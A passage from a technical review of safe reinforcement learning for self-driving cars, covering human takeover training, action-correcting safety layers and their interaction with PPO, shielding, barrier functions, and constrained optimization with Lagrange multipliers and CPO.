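| PPL | Takeovers | 2,900 of 10,000 steps, 12 minutes | No total given | – | 76% |
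| PPO with collision penalty | Reward | None in 1 million steps | 24,340 | 24 | 69% |
| SAC with collision penalty | Reward | None in 1 million steps | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |

The rates per 1,000 steps come from simple division, and the hour for PVP comes from a similar run with a gamepad. The last two rows are from the HACO experiments.

None of the takeover methods trains the car with PPO, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names PPO and SAC as the dominant algorithms in the field. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own recent policy, but during a takeover someone else chooses the actions. These studies used PPO to train the artificial experts and as a baseline.

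PPO had about 800 times as many collisions as HACO in training, but much of that gap comes from training for a million steps instead of 30,000. Per step, PPO collided 24 times as often as HACO, and SAC less than three times as often. Even this comparison is rough, because the million-step runs include the later part of training, when the car drives more competently. The main benefit of the human supervisor may be that the car needs fewer steps to learn, and so has fewer chances to crash.

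Test success is less certain than the table suggests. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO as a baseline for PVP, it succeeded in only 14 percent of test drives, after more human steering and 130 collisions. The supervisor used a keyboard instead of a wheel, and there was only one run. Three HACO researchers also worked on PVP, so unfamiliarity with HACO probably doesn't explain the low score. PVP's score comes from its best checkpoint, which favours it somewhat.

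Test maps can also overlap with training maps without anyone noticing. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that MetaDrive's default setting of 100 scenarios mapped its supposedly new test scenes onto scenes from the training set. There is no evidence that this affected the takeover studies, but it is a reason to check their configurations before relying on their test scores.

### Slow reactions and tired supervisors

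In the Pong experiment, a person needed 0.8 seconds to judge a situation. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time. Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down, but they acknowledge that their scheme does not suit tasks that are inherently fast.

When a person reacts late, the car may already be correcting its mistake by the time they press the paddle, and a fixed penalty then falls on the correction. This hurt learning in the HACO experiments, where a car given a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover learned to stay where it started and never completed a test drive. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the penalty depend on how far the car's action differs in direction from the person's, so a car already doing the right thing receives almost no penalty. They apply the penalty only at the first step of a takeover.

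This protects the learning, but it does not make the person react faster. Thirty collisions in 50 minutes is one every 100 seconds, even with an attentive supervisor whose hands were on the wheel. Some of these collisions were with cones, and simulated traffic is hard to judge from a screen. In the PVP experiments, a person who drove unaided for 30,000 steps had 39 collisions, a slightly higher rate than HACO's in training. Supervision seems to have reduced the risk to roughly that of a person driving in the simulator, a level that would be unacceptable on a road.

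PPL deals with the delay more directly by giving the supervisor about a second's warning. In its standard form, though, it makes the forecast by running the simulator ahead, which can't be done with real traffic. Cai and colleagues also tested a simple formula that predicts the car's own motion and treats all other vehicles as stationary. With an artificial expert as the supervisor, success fell only from 81 to 78 percent. The formula can predict a collision with a parked van but not another driver cutting in.

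There is less evidence about how much takeovers tire the supervisor. The HACO sessions lasted about an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards. Li and colleagues also found that frequent, short takeovers taught the car better than rare, long ones, which produced a car that succeeded in only 40 percent of test drives. Frequent takeovers are presumably also more demanding for the supervisor. In a questionnaire for the PVP study, where 5 meant the least stress, supervisors gave HACO 2.3 and PVP 4.7. They found it exhausting to correct a car whose actions varied at random, so Peng and colleagues made PVP's actions deterministic. PPO would bring the problem back because it samples its actions.

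None of these studies measured a supervisor's performance over a whole working day. The closest evidence comes from EGPO, where Peng and colleagues replaced the expert with weaker ones, one completing 60 percent of drives and another 30 percent. Collisions in training increased and the final policy got worse. A tired person might well have a similar effect, and PVP explicitly assumes that the supervisor is attentive throughout.

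Some systems let the car request help, so a person doesn't have to watch it all the time. Earlier versions requested help when several copies of the policy disagreed about what to do. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes two drives in which this method failed. In one, the vehicle ahead suddenly turned right and the person saw a need to intervene, but the measured disagreement stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In the other, the car requested help on a curve it could already handle.

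Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, learns from an initial period of full supervision to predict when the person would step in. It requests help when that prediction exceeds a threshold, and the requests become rarer as the car's actions approach the person's. Cai and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over a method based on disagreement.

AIM's predictor has the same weakness as the Atari Blocker because it learns what is dangerous from past takeovers. If it fails to recognise a new hazard, it doesn't ask for help, and the person may be looking elsewhere. Peng and colleagues object in the PVP study that someone in a car that decides when to ask for help is exposed to whatever the car does between requests. In a simulator, a missed request only leads to a reset, and saving hours of watching is well worth that. On a road, the person could stop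 watching only if the predictor almost never missed a danger, and in the Road Runner experiment it took 16 million frames to discover that the classifier was missing some.

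## What does PPO learn from an action it did not take?

When an intervention layer overrules the policy, the time step has both a proposed action, which the policy chose, and an executed action, which produced the next state and the reward. The takeover methods in MetaDrive use off-policy algorithms to handle this. PPO is on-policy, so its update formula assumes that the policy chose the actions in the data. What PPO learns from a correction therefore depends on how the layer corrects the action and which action the program stores.

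### Three ways of correcting an action

Krasowski and colleagues define replacement, projection and masking with one safety function, φ(s, a). It equals 1 if a check has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions but must never pass an unsafe one.

Replacement leaves a verified action alone and otherwise executes a substitute ψ(s):

a_exec = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

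The substitute action depends only on the state, so it may be unrelated to the proposed action. Some systems draw it at random from the safe actions. Others call a fallback controller, which is the only practical choice when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions.

Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one:

a_exec = the action â with φ(s, â) = 1 that minimises dist(a, â)

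For continuous controls such as acceleration, the distance is usually the squared difference between the two actions, as in the safety filters that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared but safety requires braking at 1 or harder, projection makes the car brake at exactly 1, whereas a fallback controller might brake at 4.5. Projection does not suit the six manoeuvres of the lane-change study, because neither keeping the lane nor aborting is obviously closer to changing lanes.

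Masking acts before the policy chooses. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over all safe actions a′)

Masking requires the program to check every action at every step, while replacement needs only one safe alternative. Checking six manoeuvres takes little computation. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a linear formula that scales the full range of actions down to the safe range. If the policy can choose accelerations from −4 to +4 and only −2 to +2 is safe, the formula halves every choice, including those that were already safe. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. In traffic, the safe range is often off-centre, for example from −4 to −1 behind a braking van, and no range centred on 0 fits inside that.

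*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides masking and replacement as software wrappers for a training environment, called a pre-shield and a post-shield respectively. The pre-shield works only with learning algorithms that accept a mask. If no action passes the check, the masking formula would divide by zero, so the pre-shield allows the actions with the lowest computed risk.

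### Four ways of recording the step

After replacement or projection, the program must decide what to store. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records:

- The proposed action, with the reward that followed ("naive").
- The proposed action, with a penalty added to that reward ("adaption penalty").
- The executed action, with the reward that followed ("safe action").
- Two entries, one for the penalised proposed action and one for the executed action ("both").

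In a one-step example with invented numbers, a van is alongside the car, and the policy keeps its lane with probability 0.5, changes lanes with probability 0.4 and aborts with probability 0.1. Keeping the lane earns 0 and aborting earns −1. Changing lanes is unsafe, so the safety layer replaces it with an abort. The average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.5. Each action's advantage is its reward minus this average.

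| What the program does | Keep | Change | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the proposed action | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stores the proposed action with a penalty of −10 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +3.5 |
| Stores the executed action | +0.5 | No data | −0.5 |
| Masks the lane change | +0.167 | No data | −0.833 |

Without a penalty, changing lanes and aborting have the same advantage because they lead to the same result. PPO still learns to propose the lane change less often, but only because aborting is worse than keeping the lane. If the layer replaced the lane change with keeping the lane, the average reward would be −0.1, and both keeping and changing would have an advantage of +0.1. PPO would then make the dangerous lane change more probable. The EGPO car that steered for the edge of the road learned to do so in much the same way.

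A small penalty prevents this. When the layer substitutes keeping the lane, any penalty above about 0.17 points gives the lane change a negative advantage. But a penalty of 10 also gives aborting an advantage of +3.5, even though aborting is worse than keeping the lane, so PPO may raise the probability of aborting for a while. As the policy proposes fewer lane changes, the average reward recovers and the advantage of aborting turns negative again.

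A large penalty can also make smaller differences between advantages harder to learn from. Many implementations of PPO divide the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. In this example, the penalty raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 5.3, so the one-point difference between keeping the lane and aborting becomes 0.19 after rescaling instead of 2. PPO then learns little about which safe action is better until interventions become rare.

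Storing the executed action makes PPO adjust the wrong action. Aborting appears in half of the data, although the policy chose it only a tenth of the time, and the lane change does not appear at all. A policy network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. With this data, the first update leaves the score of the lane change unchanged and lowers the score of aborting five times as much as it would with the proposed action. If the program also applied the penalty to the executed action, PPO would learn to avoid the manoeuvre that prevented the crash. Storing both entries penalises the lane change correctly, but aborting still appears five times too often.

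### Which probability belongs in PPO's ratio?

Storing the proposed action keeps the data on-policy if the layer counts as part of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues express this as a change to the transition probabilities T:

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if φ(s, a) = 1, and the average of T(s, ã, s′) over the possible replacements ã otherwise

The reward function changes in the same way. In this modified environment, choosing "change lanes" next to a van leads to an abort. The policy chose that action with probability 0.4, so PPO's ratio of new to old probability starts at 1 and the usual formula applies.

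The argument holds only if the layer behaves the same way throughout training. If engineers retrain a classifier halfway through, the environment changes and the value function is out of date. The policy's inputs must also include whatever the layer reacts to. If the layer responds to a vehicle two lanes away that is missing from the policy's 21 input numbers, its interventions look random given those inputs.

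The ratio is wrong when the program stores the executed action. If it stores the abort with its own probability of 0.1, the ratio starts at 1, even though aborts made up half of the data. A correct weight for these samples would be 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so PPO counts them five times too heavily. If the program instead pairs the abort with the stored probability of the lane change, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 before any update, far below the clipping limit of 0.8. Because the advantage is negative, PPO's objective uses the clipped term, and the sample has no effect on the policy.

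With continuous actions, the distortion can be larger. PPO usually samples an acceleration from a bell curve centred on a value the network outputs. Emergency braking may be ten standard deviations from that centre. In the first update, it would then shift the centre ten times as strongly as an action one standard deviation away with the same advantage.

Masking needs the renormalised probability in both halves of the ratio:

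r = π_m,new(a | s) / π_m,old(a | s)

In the example, the masked probability of keeping the lane is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.833. If the program stored the raw probability of 0.5 but computed the new probability with the mask, the ratio would be 1.67 before the first update. Clipping would then remove the gradient that makes a good action more probable, but PPO would still lower the probability of a bad action with the same ratio.

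Using raw probabilities in both halves of the ratio is a less obvious mistake. Suppose an update moves them from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.28 and 0.12. With the second action masked, the other two still have probabilities of 0.833 and 0.167, so the car drives as before. But the raw ratio for keeping the lane has reached the clipping limit of 1.2, so PPO stops reinforcing that action.

Saunders and colleagues describe a variant of their scheme, "action pruning", in which the program receives a penalty for a blocked action and must choose another. If the program redraws from the same probabilities until a safe action comes up, it selects each safe action with its masked, renormalised probability. A program that stores only the final action must therefore store that probability with it.

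### Why projection gives PPO less to learn from

Suppose that only accelerations of −1 or below are safe, and the policy samples its proposals from a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. About 98 percent of the proposals are above −1, and projection turns all of them into −1. A proposal of 0 therefore leads to the same next state and reward as a proposal of +3. Their advantages are equal, so they give PPO no signal that 0 was closer to being safe.

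A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the difference between the two proposals. If the penalty is one point per metre per second squared, the proposal of 0 loses 1 point and the proposal of +3 loses 4. Krasowski and colleagues trace this form of penalty to Wang's 2022 study of motion planners.

Another approach is to include the projection in the gradient. Krasowski and colleagues report that Gros, Zanon and Bemporad argued in 2020 that policy-gradient methods such as PPO need this for stable learning. Value-based Q-learning needed no modification in their work as long as it stored the proposed action.

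One way to do this is to calculate how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. With acceleration alone, the executed action stays at −1 whatever the policy proposes, so this gradient is zero. With steering and acceleration together, and a straight boundary between safe and unsafe actions, the executed action can still move along the boundary. The gradient then helps the policy choose among the actions on the boundary, but it does not pull the proposal back to the safe side, as a penalty would. Krasowski and colleagues found little theory on the subject and left open whether the gradient needs correcting in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

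Projection also makes the car execute many actions that are only just safe. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often left fewer safe actions at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none. A car that always follows at the shortest permitted distance would likewise have few safe actions when the vehicle ahead brakes. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, so the system still needed a fallback.

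### A benchmark with a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three corrections and the four records on two balancing tasks. In one, a motor holds a pendulum upright. In the other, a simulated four-rotor drone hovers at a fixed point in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it.

They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and the off-policy methods TD3, SAC and DQN. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. Every layer used the same invariant set, a set of states within which a suitable controller can keep the system indefinitely. An action passed the check if every state it could lead to at the next step was in this set.

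No system with a layer violated the safety requirement during training or afterwards, whereas the systems without one did so even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, which Krasowski and colleagues treat as the main test, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned the highest average reward when the program stored the proposed action. It also intervened less often than projection. Masking worked well with discrete actions, but its linear formula for continuous actions had mixed results on the quadrotor.

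Adding a penalty to the proposed action gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection. On average, these policies also received more reward than policies trained without a layer. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised one, helped projection but hurt replacement, and the harm was clearest with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to replacement actions usually being further than projected actions from what the policy would have chosen. They recommend storing the penalised proposed action where possible and using the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

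The advice on records should carry over to driving, because the problem comes from PPO's formula. The ranking of the three corrections is less certain to hold, because it is based on an average over five algorithms, only two of which are versions of PPO. Both tasks also reward the system for staying near a resting point where it is safe. A car that has to merge before an exit earns more reward by moving close to other vehicles, so safety and reward conflict much more often.

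A random safe action is also only a small setback for a drone, since it can return to its position. In traffic, a random manoeuvre may surprise the driver behind. Even hard braking can make collisions more frequent, as it did in the CARLA experiments of Zhang and colleagues, although their layer, unlike the benchmark's, had no proof of safety.

Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably transfer to real systems, because engineers often reduce a complex system to a simple model plus a bounded disturbance. This is plausible for wind acting on a drone. Other drivers' behavior is harder to model this way, because a bound wide enough to include every sudden lane change could leave the car with hardly any safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues call for comparisons on more complex tasks.

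Their survey lists 18 studies of provably safe learning for driving, of which seven use replacement, five projection and six masking, but it describes only two direct comparisons. In a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control, Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Wang's 2022 study, a masked policy reached its goal less often than one with projection, though the masked policy had only three actions to choose from. The two studies measured different things, so they do not establish which correction is better for driving.

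For now, the type of action is probably a better guide to choosing a method than the benchmark ranking. A policy that chooses among a few manoeuvres can use masking or replacement fairly easily. For a policy that controls steering and acceleration directly, the simplest option is a fallback controller with a penalty, which Krasowski and colleagues found to be among the best in their tests.

### Is the policy safe without the layer?

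A car can drive for hours without a collision while its policy keeps proposing dangerous actions. This is a particular risk with masking, because unsafe actions never enter the data and so PPO's updates don't directly lower their scores. Suppose masked training in the one-step example continues until the car keeps its lane 99 percent of the time. If nothing else affects the three scores, the policy will still change lanes into the van about 15 percent of the time once engineers remove the mask.

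A penalty for unsafe proposals reduces this risk but does not always remove it. Saunders and colleagues penalized their Pong program for every blocked action, but after mastering the game it still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games. To find out why, they switched off learning, random action choice, or both, and counted the attempted catastrophes per game.

| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
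|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Attempts at catastrophic actions became less frequent only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier lesson as it adapts to new data. While the program continued to learn, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. At one in a billion, the program almost never tries the action, so the data contain no penalties for it. Updates from other situations can then raise its probability again, with no penalties to counter them. PPO can have the same problem because it keeps no old data.

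Removing the randomness while learning continued made the attempts more frequent. Perhaps the dangerous action occasionally became the most probable, and the program then chose it every time until the penalties took effect. The zero in the last cell is encouraging, but it comes from a fixed policy in a game with a very simple safety rule.

A recent shielding method shows that a system can be safe even though its policy is not. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set in which this controller can hold the system. The shield also uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a range of uncertainty, to learn how the system moves. Each proposed action goes through the following check:

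1. The models predict the state after the proposed action.
2. They then predict a fixed number of further steps under the backup controller, including the growing uncertainty.
3. If the whole predicted range stays within the safety limits and ends inside the invariant set, the system executes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead.

Goodall tested the method on ten control tasks, two of them simplified roads with a speed limit. At the end of training, the shielded system had no violations in any task, averaged over five runs, but the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield. Some violations occurred earlier in training, before the models had become accurate.

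The training procedure helps explain this. The policy learned with A2C, a policy-gradient method, from short simulated runs inside the Gaussian-process models, with the shield inactive. Goodall preferred A2C to PPO because PPO calls for longer runs, in which prediction errors would accumulate. If a simulated run broke a safety limit, the program ended it and set all later rewards to zero. This may be a weak deterrent. In a run of 20 steps that earns one point per step, a violation at step 18 loses only two points, and a risky action may well earn more. The method can work with an unsafe policy because its safety argument depends on the shield and the backup controller, which stay in place.

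One of the ten tasks used a simulated hopping robot, and the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but the backup controller chose all of its actions.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aim to train a policy that no longer needs its safety layer. They argue that a policy trained only behind a filter may never learn the constraint, while a policy trained only with safety rewards can still take unsafe actions during training and depends heavily on how the designer weights those rewards. Their method combines the two by training the policy with PPO in simulation while a filter corrects unsafe actions, and adding a reward that depends on how safe the policy's proposed action was before correction.

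The filter and the reward are based on a control barrier function h, which is positive as long as the robot is safe. At each step h may fall only to a fixed fraction ρ of its present value:

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(present state)

For a car that must stay 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, h could be the gap minus 5. With ρ = 0.8, a gap of 15 metres may shrink to no less than 13 metres in one step. If the policy proposed an action that would shorten the gap to 11 metres, the filter would correct the action and the policy would lose reward.

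Yang and colleagues report that a Unitree G1 humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. They had trained its policy entirely in simulation while randomly varying the physical conditions. On the robot, the policy uses the mean of its action distribution instead of sampling from it.

Combining correction with a penalty cannot fully explain this success, because the Pong program had both. One difference is that Saunders and colleagues counted the Pong program's attempts while it was still learning, whereas the humanoid used a finished policy that did not choose actions at random. Under those same conditions, the Pong program made no attempts.

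In Pong, the penalty came only when the program attempted a catastrophe. A reward based on a barrier function can penalise a proposal earlier, because the proposal can break the barrier condition while the robot is still well clear of the obstacle. In the car example, the proposal to close the gap to 11 metres would reduce the reward with 6 metres to spare. PPO therefore gets information about the danger from ordinary driving as well as from rare mistakes. Goodall's policy received no penalty for unsafe proposals, and its updates included no experience of the shield correcting them.

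The evidence for safety without a layer is also weaker than the evidence for safety with one. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on safety for actions that satisfy the barrier condition, but nothing ensures that the policy's actions still satisfy it after the filter is removed. A robot that climbs stairs in a demonstration may still fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the demonstration would be unlikely to reveal this. Unlike a robot climbing stairs, a car must also respond to other drivers, such as one in the next lane who speeds up to close a gap.

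Before removing a layer, engineers can estimate the risk by stopping the training, letting the car drive in a simulator with the layer on, and counting how often the policy proposes an unsafe action. This count may underestimate the risk. Without the layer, the first mistake can put the car in a situation that the layer had always prevented, such as being half in an occupied lane, and the policy has not been trained to get out of it.

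Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because humanoid robots have limited computing power and imprecise estimates of their own state. A car has room for a larger computer, so removing the filter helps less.

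## What does a safety constraint in the training objective guarantee?

A constraint in the training objective limits how much harm the policy may cause on average. Unlike an intervention layer, it does not check each action, and the car carries out whatever the policy chooses. Engineers only have to define what counts as harm and how much they will accept.

### A budget for collisions

In a constrained Markov decision process, the program receives a cost c at each step as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

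maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, discount costs in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision 200 steps into the drive then counts as only 0.13, so a discounted budget of 0.01 permits more crashes than it seems to. The examples below count every collision as 1.

When safety has a separate budget d, a policy can't make up for exceeding it by saving time, as it could with a penalty in the reward. But the objective doesn't reward further safety once a policy is below the budget. If two equally fast policies are both below it, one with a single collision in 1,000 drives scores no better than one with ten.

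*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best policy may have to act at random. Suppose the car makes one decision per drive. It can wait for a large gap, which never causes a collision, or squeeze into a small one, which saves time but causes a collision on 5 percent of attempts. With a budget of 0.01 expected collisions per drive, the best policy squeezes in at random on an average of one drive in five.

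### PPO with a Lagrange multiplier

PPO maximises a single quantity, so the constraint has to become part of that quantity. The usual method subtracts any excess cost, multiplied by a number λ called the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is the same for every policy. Maximising L is then the same as maximising the return with the reward r − λc, which is an ordinary penalty of λ points per collision. The difference is that the program adjusts the penalty during training:

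new λ = max( 0, λ + α × (measured cost − d) )

where α is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price. It rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it.

To update the policy, the program also trains a second value function, which predicts future costs. This gives a cost advantage A_C(s, a), the extra cost to expect from taking action a in state s. The program combines it with the reward advantage A_R:

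A(s, a) = A_R(s, a) − λ × A_C(s, a)

PPO's clipped objective then uses this combined advantage in place of the usual one. The result is known as PPO-Lagrangian.

Suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per episode, where an episode is one simulated drive. The multiplier is 10, the step size is 50, and the latest batch of drives averaged 0.05 collisions per episode. The new multiplier is 10 + 50 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 12.

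Raising the multiplier can make PPO discourage an action it would otherwise have reinforced. Suppose that squeezing into a gap has a reward advantage of +3 and raises the expected number of collisions by 0.27. With a multiplier of 10, the combined advantage is 3 − 2.7 = +0.3, so PPO makes the manoeuvre more probable. With a multiplier of 12, it is 3 − 3.24 = −0.24, so PPO makes it less probable. If the batch had contained no collisions, the multiplier would have fallen to 9.5.

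Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the right multiplier leads to the best policy within the budget if the problem is convex or linear. A neural network policy's return is neither convex nor linear in the network's parameters, so the theory is only a guide. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) write in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs for these methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore exceed the budget during training before the penalty takes full effect.

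### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues developed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the budget. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the old one. It also restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies within a distance δ of the current one. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the car visited.

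Within the trust region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage that also satisfies

J_C(π_old) + average of A_C(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The left side estimates the new policy's cost from drives with the old policy. The estimate is imperfect because the new policy will reach different states, but the error is small if the two policies are similar. Achiam and colleagues prove that

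J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any one state, from choosing actions with the new policy instead of the old one.

This limit can be very loose. With d = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and invented values of δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.001, it is 0.01 + 0.44 = 0.45. A single update could then raise the rate from one crash in 100 drives to 45 without exceeding the limit. The limit shows why smaller updates are safer, but it does not guarantee a low crash rate.

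The practical algorithm does not keep even this guarantee. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would never exceed the budget if the first policy met it, but they expected its steps to be too small to be useful. The version they ran uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance, all estimated from a limited number of drives. The bound does not cover errors in these approximations or estimates. The algorithm then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the limits. If no policy in the trust region seems to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

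CPO nevertheless worked well on simulated robots that earned rewards for running in a circle or collecting objects while avoiding forbidden areas or bombs. It kept the cost close to the limit in every task, whereas a multiplier method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method exceeded the limit when it learned to run, because its cost rose faster than the multiplier could. But Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

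### A parallel version for cars

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) adapts CPO to driving. The method trains three networks: a policy, a value function for the reward, and a risk network that predicts future cost. Several simulated cars drive at once with the same policy, each starting in a different situation.

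The parallel cars address a weakness in CPO's recovery step. CPO may find no acceptable update either because the policy is bad or because the car happened to start somewhere dangerous. In the second case, a recovery step slows learning unnecessarily. Wen and colleagues therefore check each car's data separately. All the data trains the value and risk networks, but only data that allows an update within the budget changes the policy. If no car has such data, the program takes a recovery step. One drawback is that the policy usually learns nothing directly from the most dangerous drives.

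In the first of two tasks, a car travels at a constant 50 kilometres per hour around a closed loop with a lane 3 metres wide. The policy controls only the steering, and receives the car's distance from the centre line and its heading. Leaving the lane incurs a constraint cost of 100, and the limit is 1. Wen and colleagues report that in five runs, cars trained with their method stayed in the lane throughout training, while cars trained with PPO left it several times. Their method learned about 35 percent faster than CPO and over 70 percent faster than PPO. The evidence that the cars stayed in the lane is a plot of average deviation, which could hide brief departures.

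In the second task, one policy sets the acceleration of three cars that cross a junction on fixed paths. Each collision adds 50 to the safety cost, and the limit is 5, so the constraint allows about one collision in ten crossings. CPO and the parallel version settled near this limit, while PPO settled at about 30, or roughly 0.6 collisions per crossing. PPO was at a disadvantage because the reward Wen and colleagues describe has no penalty for collisions. The parallel version also reached the highest return, 0, compared with −5 for CPO and −15 for PPO.

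Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can guarantee safety constraints during learning. But in the junction task, the crash rate was around 10 percent, even though the policy controlled every car and so had no other drivers to predict.

The method above is abbreviated PCPO, as is an unrelated algorithm from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). That algorithm first updates the policy to increase reward and then moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. This projection changes the policy itself, whereas an intervention layer changes individual actions.

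### What a budget of 0.01 allows

A crash budget of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred drives. This limit applies to a policy near the end of training, in the traffic it trained on. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that multiplier methods do not bound violations during training.

An average also doesn't show which drives end in a crash. Suppose motorcycles appear in 1 percent of training drives, and the car hits every one of them but nothing else. It meets the budget exactly. In a city where motorcycles appear in 5 percent of drives, the same policy crashes five times as often.

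A constraint can limit the tail of the cost distribution, meaning the rare drives with very high costs, instead of the average. This is useful when the cost varies in size, such as the number of seconds spent too close to other vehicles. It changes little when the cost is 1 for a drive with a collision and 0 otherwise, because an average cost of 0.01 is then the same as a 1 percent chance of a collision.

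A budget of zero would rule out collisions in theory, but the program can only check the budget on a sample of drives, and 100 drives without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 percent. The multiplier also could never fall, because the measured cost is never below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce a constraint that must hold at every step with an external mechanism, such as a safety filter.

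### Collisions too rare to measure

The measured rate of 0.05 in the worked example could come from a single collision in 20 drives. A policy whose true rate is exactly 0.01 has no collisions in about 82 percent of 20-drive batches. The multiplier falls by 0.5 after a batch with no collisions and rises by 2 after a batch with one, so it keeps changing even though the policy is exactly on budget. Measuring a rate of 0.01 to within about 0.002 takes about 2,500 drives.

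Stricter budgets make the problem worse. If a policy crashes once in 100,000 drives, only one in 5,000 batches of 20 drives contains a collision. The cost value function then has almost no collisions to learn from, and PPO discards each batch after using it.

Achiam and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a second term to the cost, a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. This gives the program a signal before anything goes wrong. It also makes the constraint stricter, and in their tests it almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. The model must still be trained on examples of unsafe states, so it may miss a danger that has not occurred in training.

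### Multipliers that overshoot

Even with accurate measurements, the multiplier tends to react too late. It adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost returns to the budget, even if the cost is already falling quickly. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues found that the multiplier can lag a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller, one that responds only to accumulated error.

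Their remedy is PID control, a standard engineering method, which adds two terms to the accumulated one. The proportional term depends on the current violation, and the derivative term depends on how fast the cost is changing. In the worked example, a proportional term with a gain of 100 would add 100 × 0.04 = 4 to the multiplier while the rate is 0.05. The penalty would immediately be 16 and would drop back to 12 when the rate returned to 0.01. With PPO on Safety Gym, the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

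PID control needs careful tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that its three gains rarely transfer well from one task to another. The paper's method continuously estimates the disturbances that push the cost away from its target, such as noise and changes in the policy, and corrects for them. It also starts with a temporary budget equal to the current cost and gradually tightens it to d. This avoids sudden jumps in the penalty but deliberately allows more violations early on. Zhang and colleagues report 74 percent fewer violations on standard benchmarks in the best case.

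A single multiplier also gives constraint violations the same weight everywhere, whether the car is on an empty road or next to a cyclist. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks can oscillate even more than a single multiplier. They may penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones, or, once the policy stops visiting a state, lose a penalty that is still needed there. The method therefore adds a term that responds immediately to a violation.

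### Cars that stay within the budget by not driving

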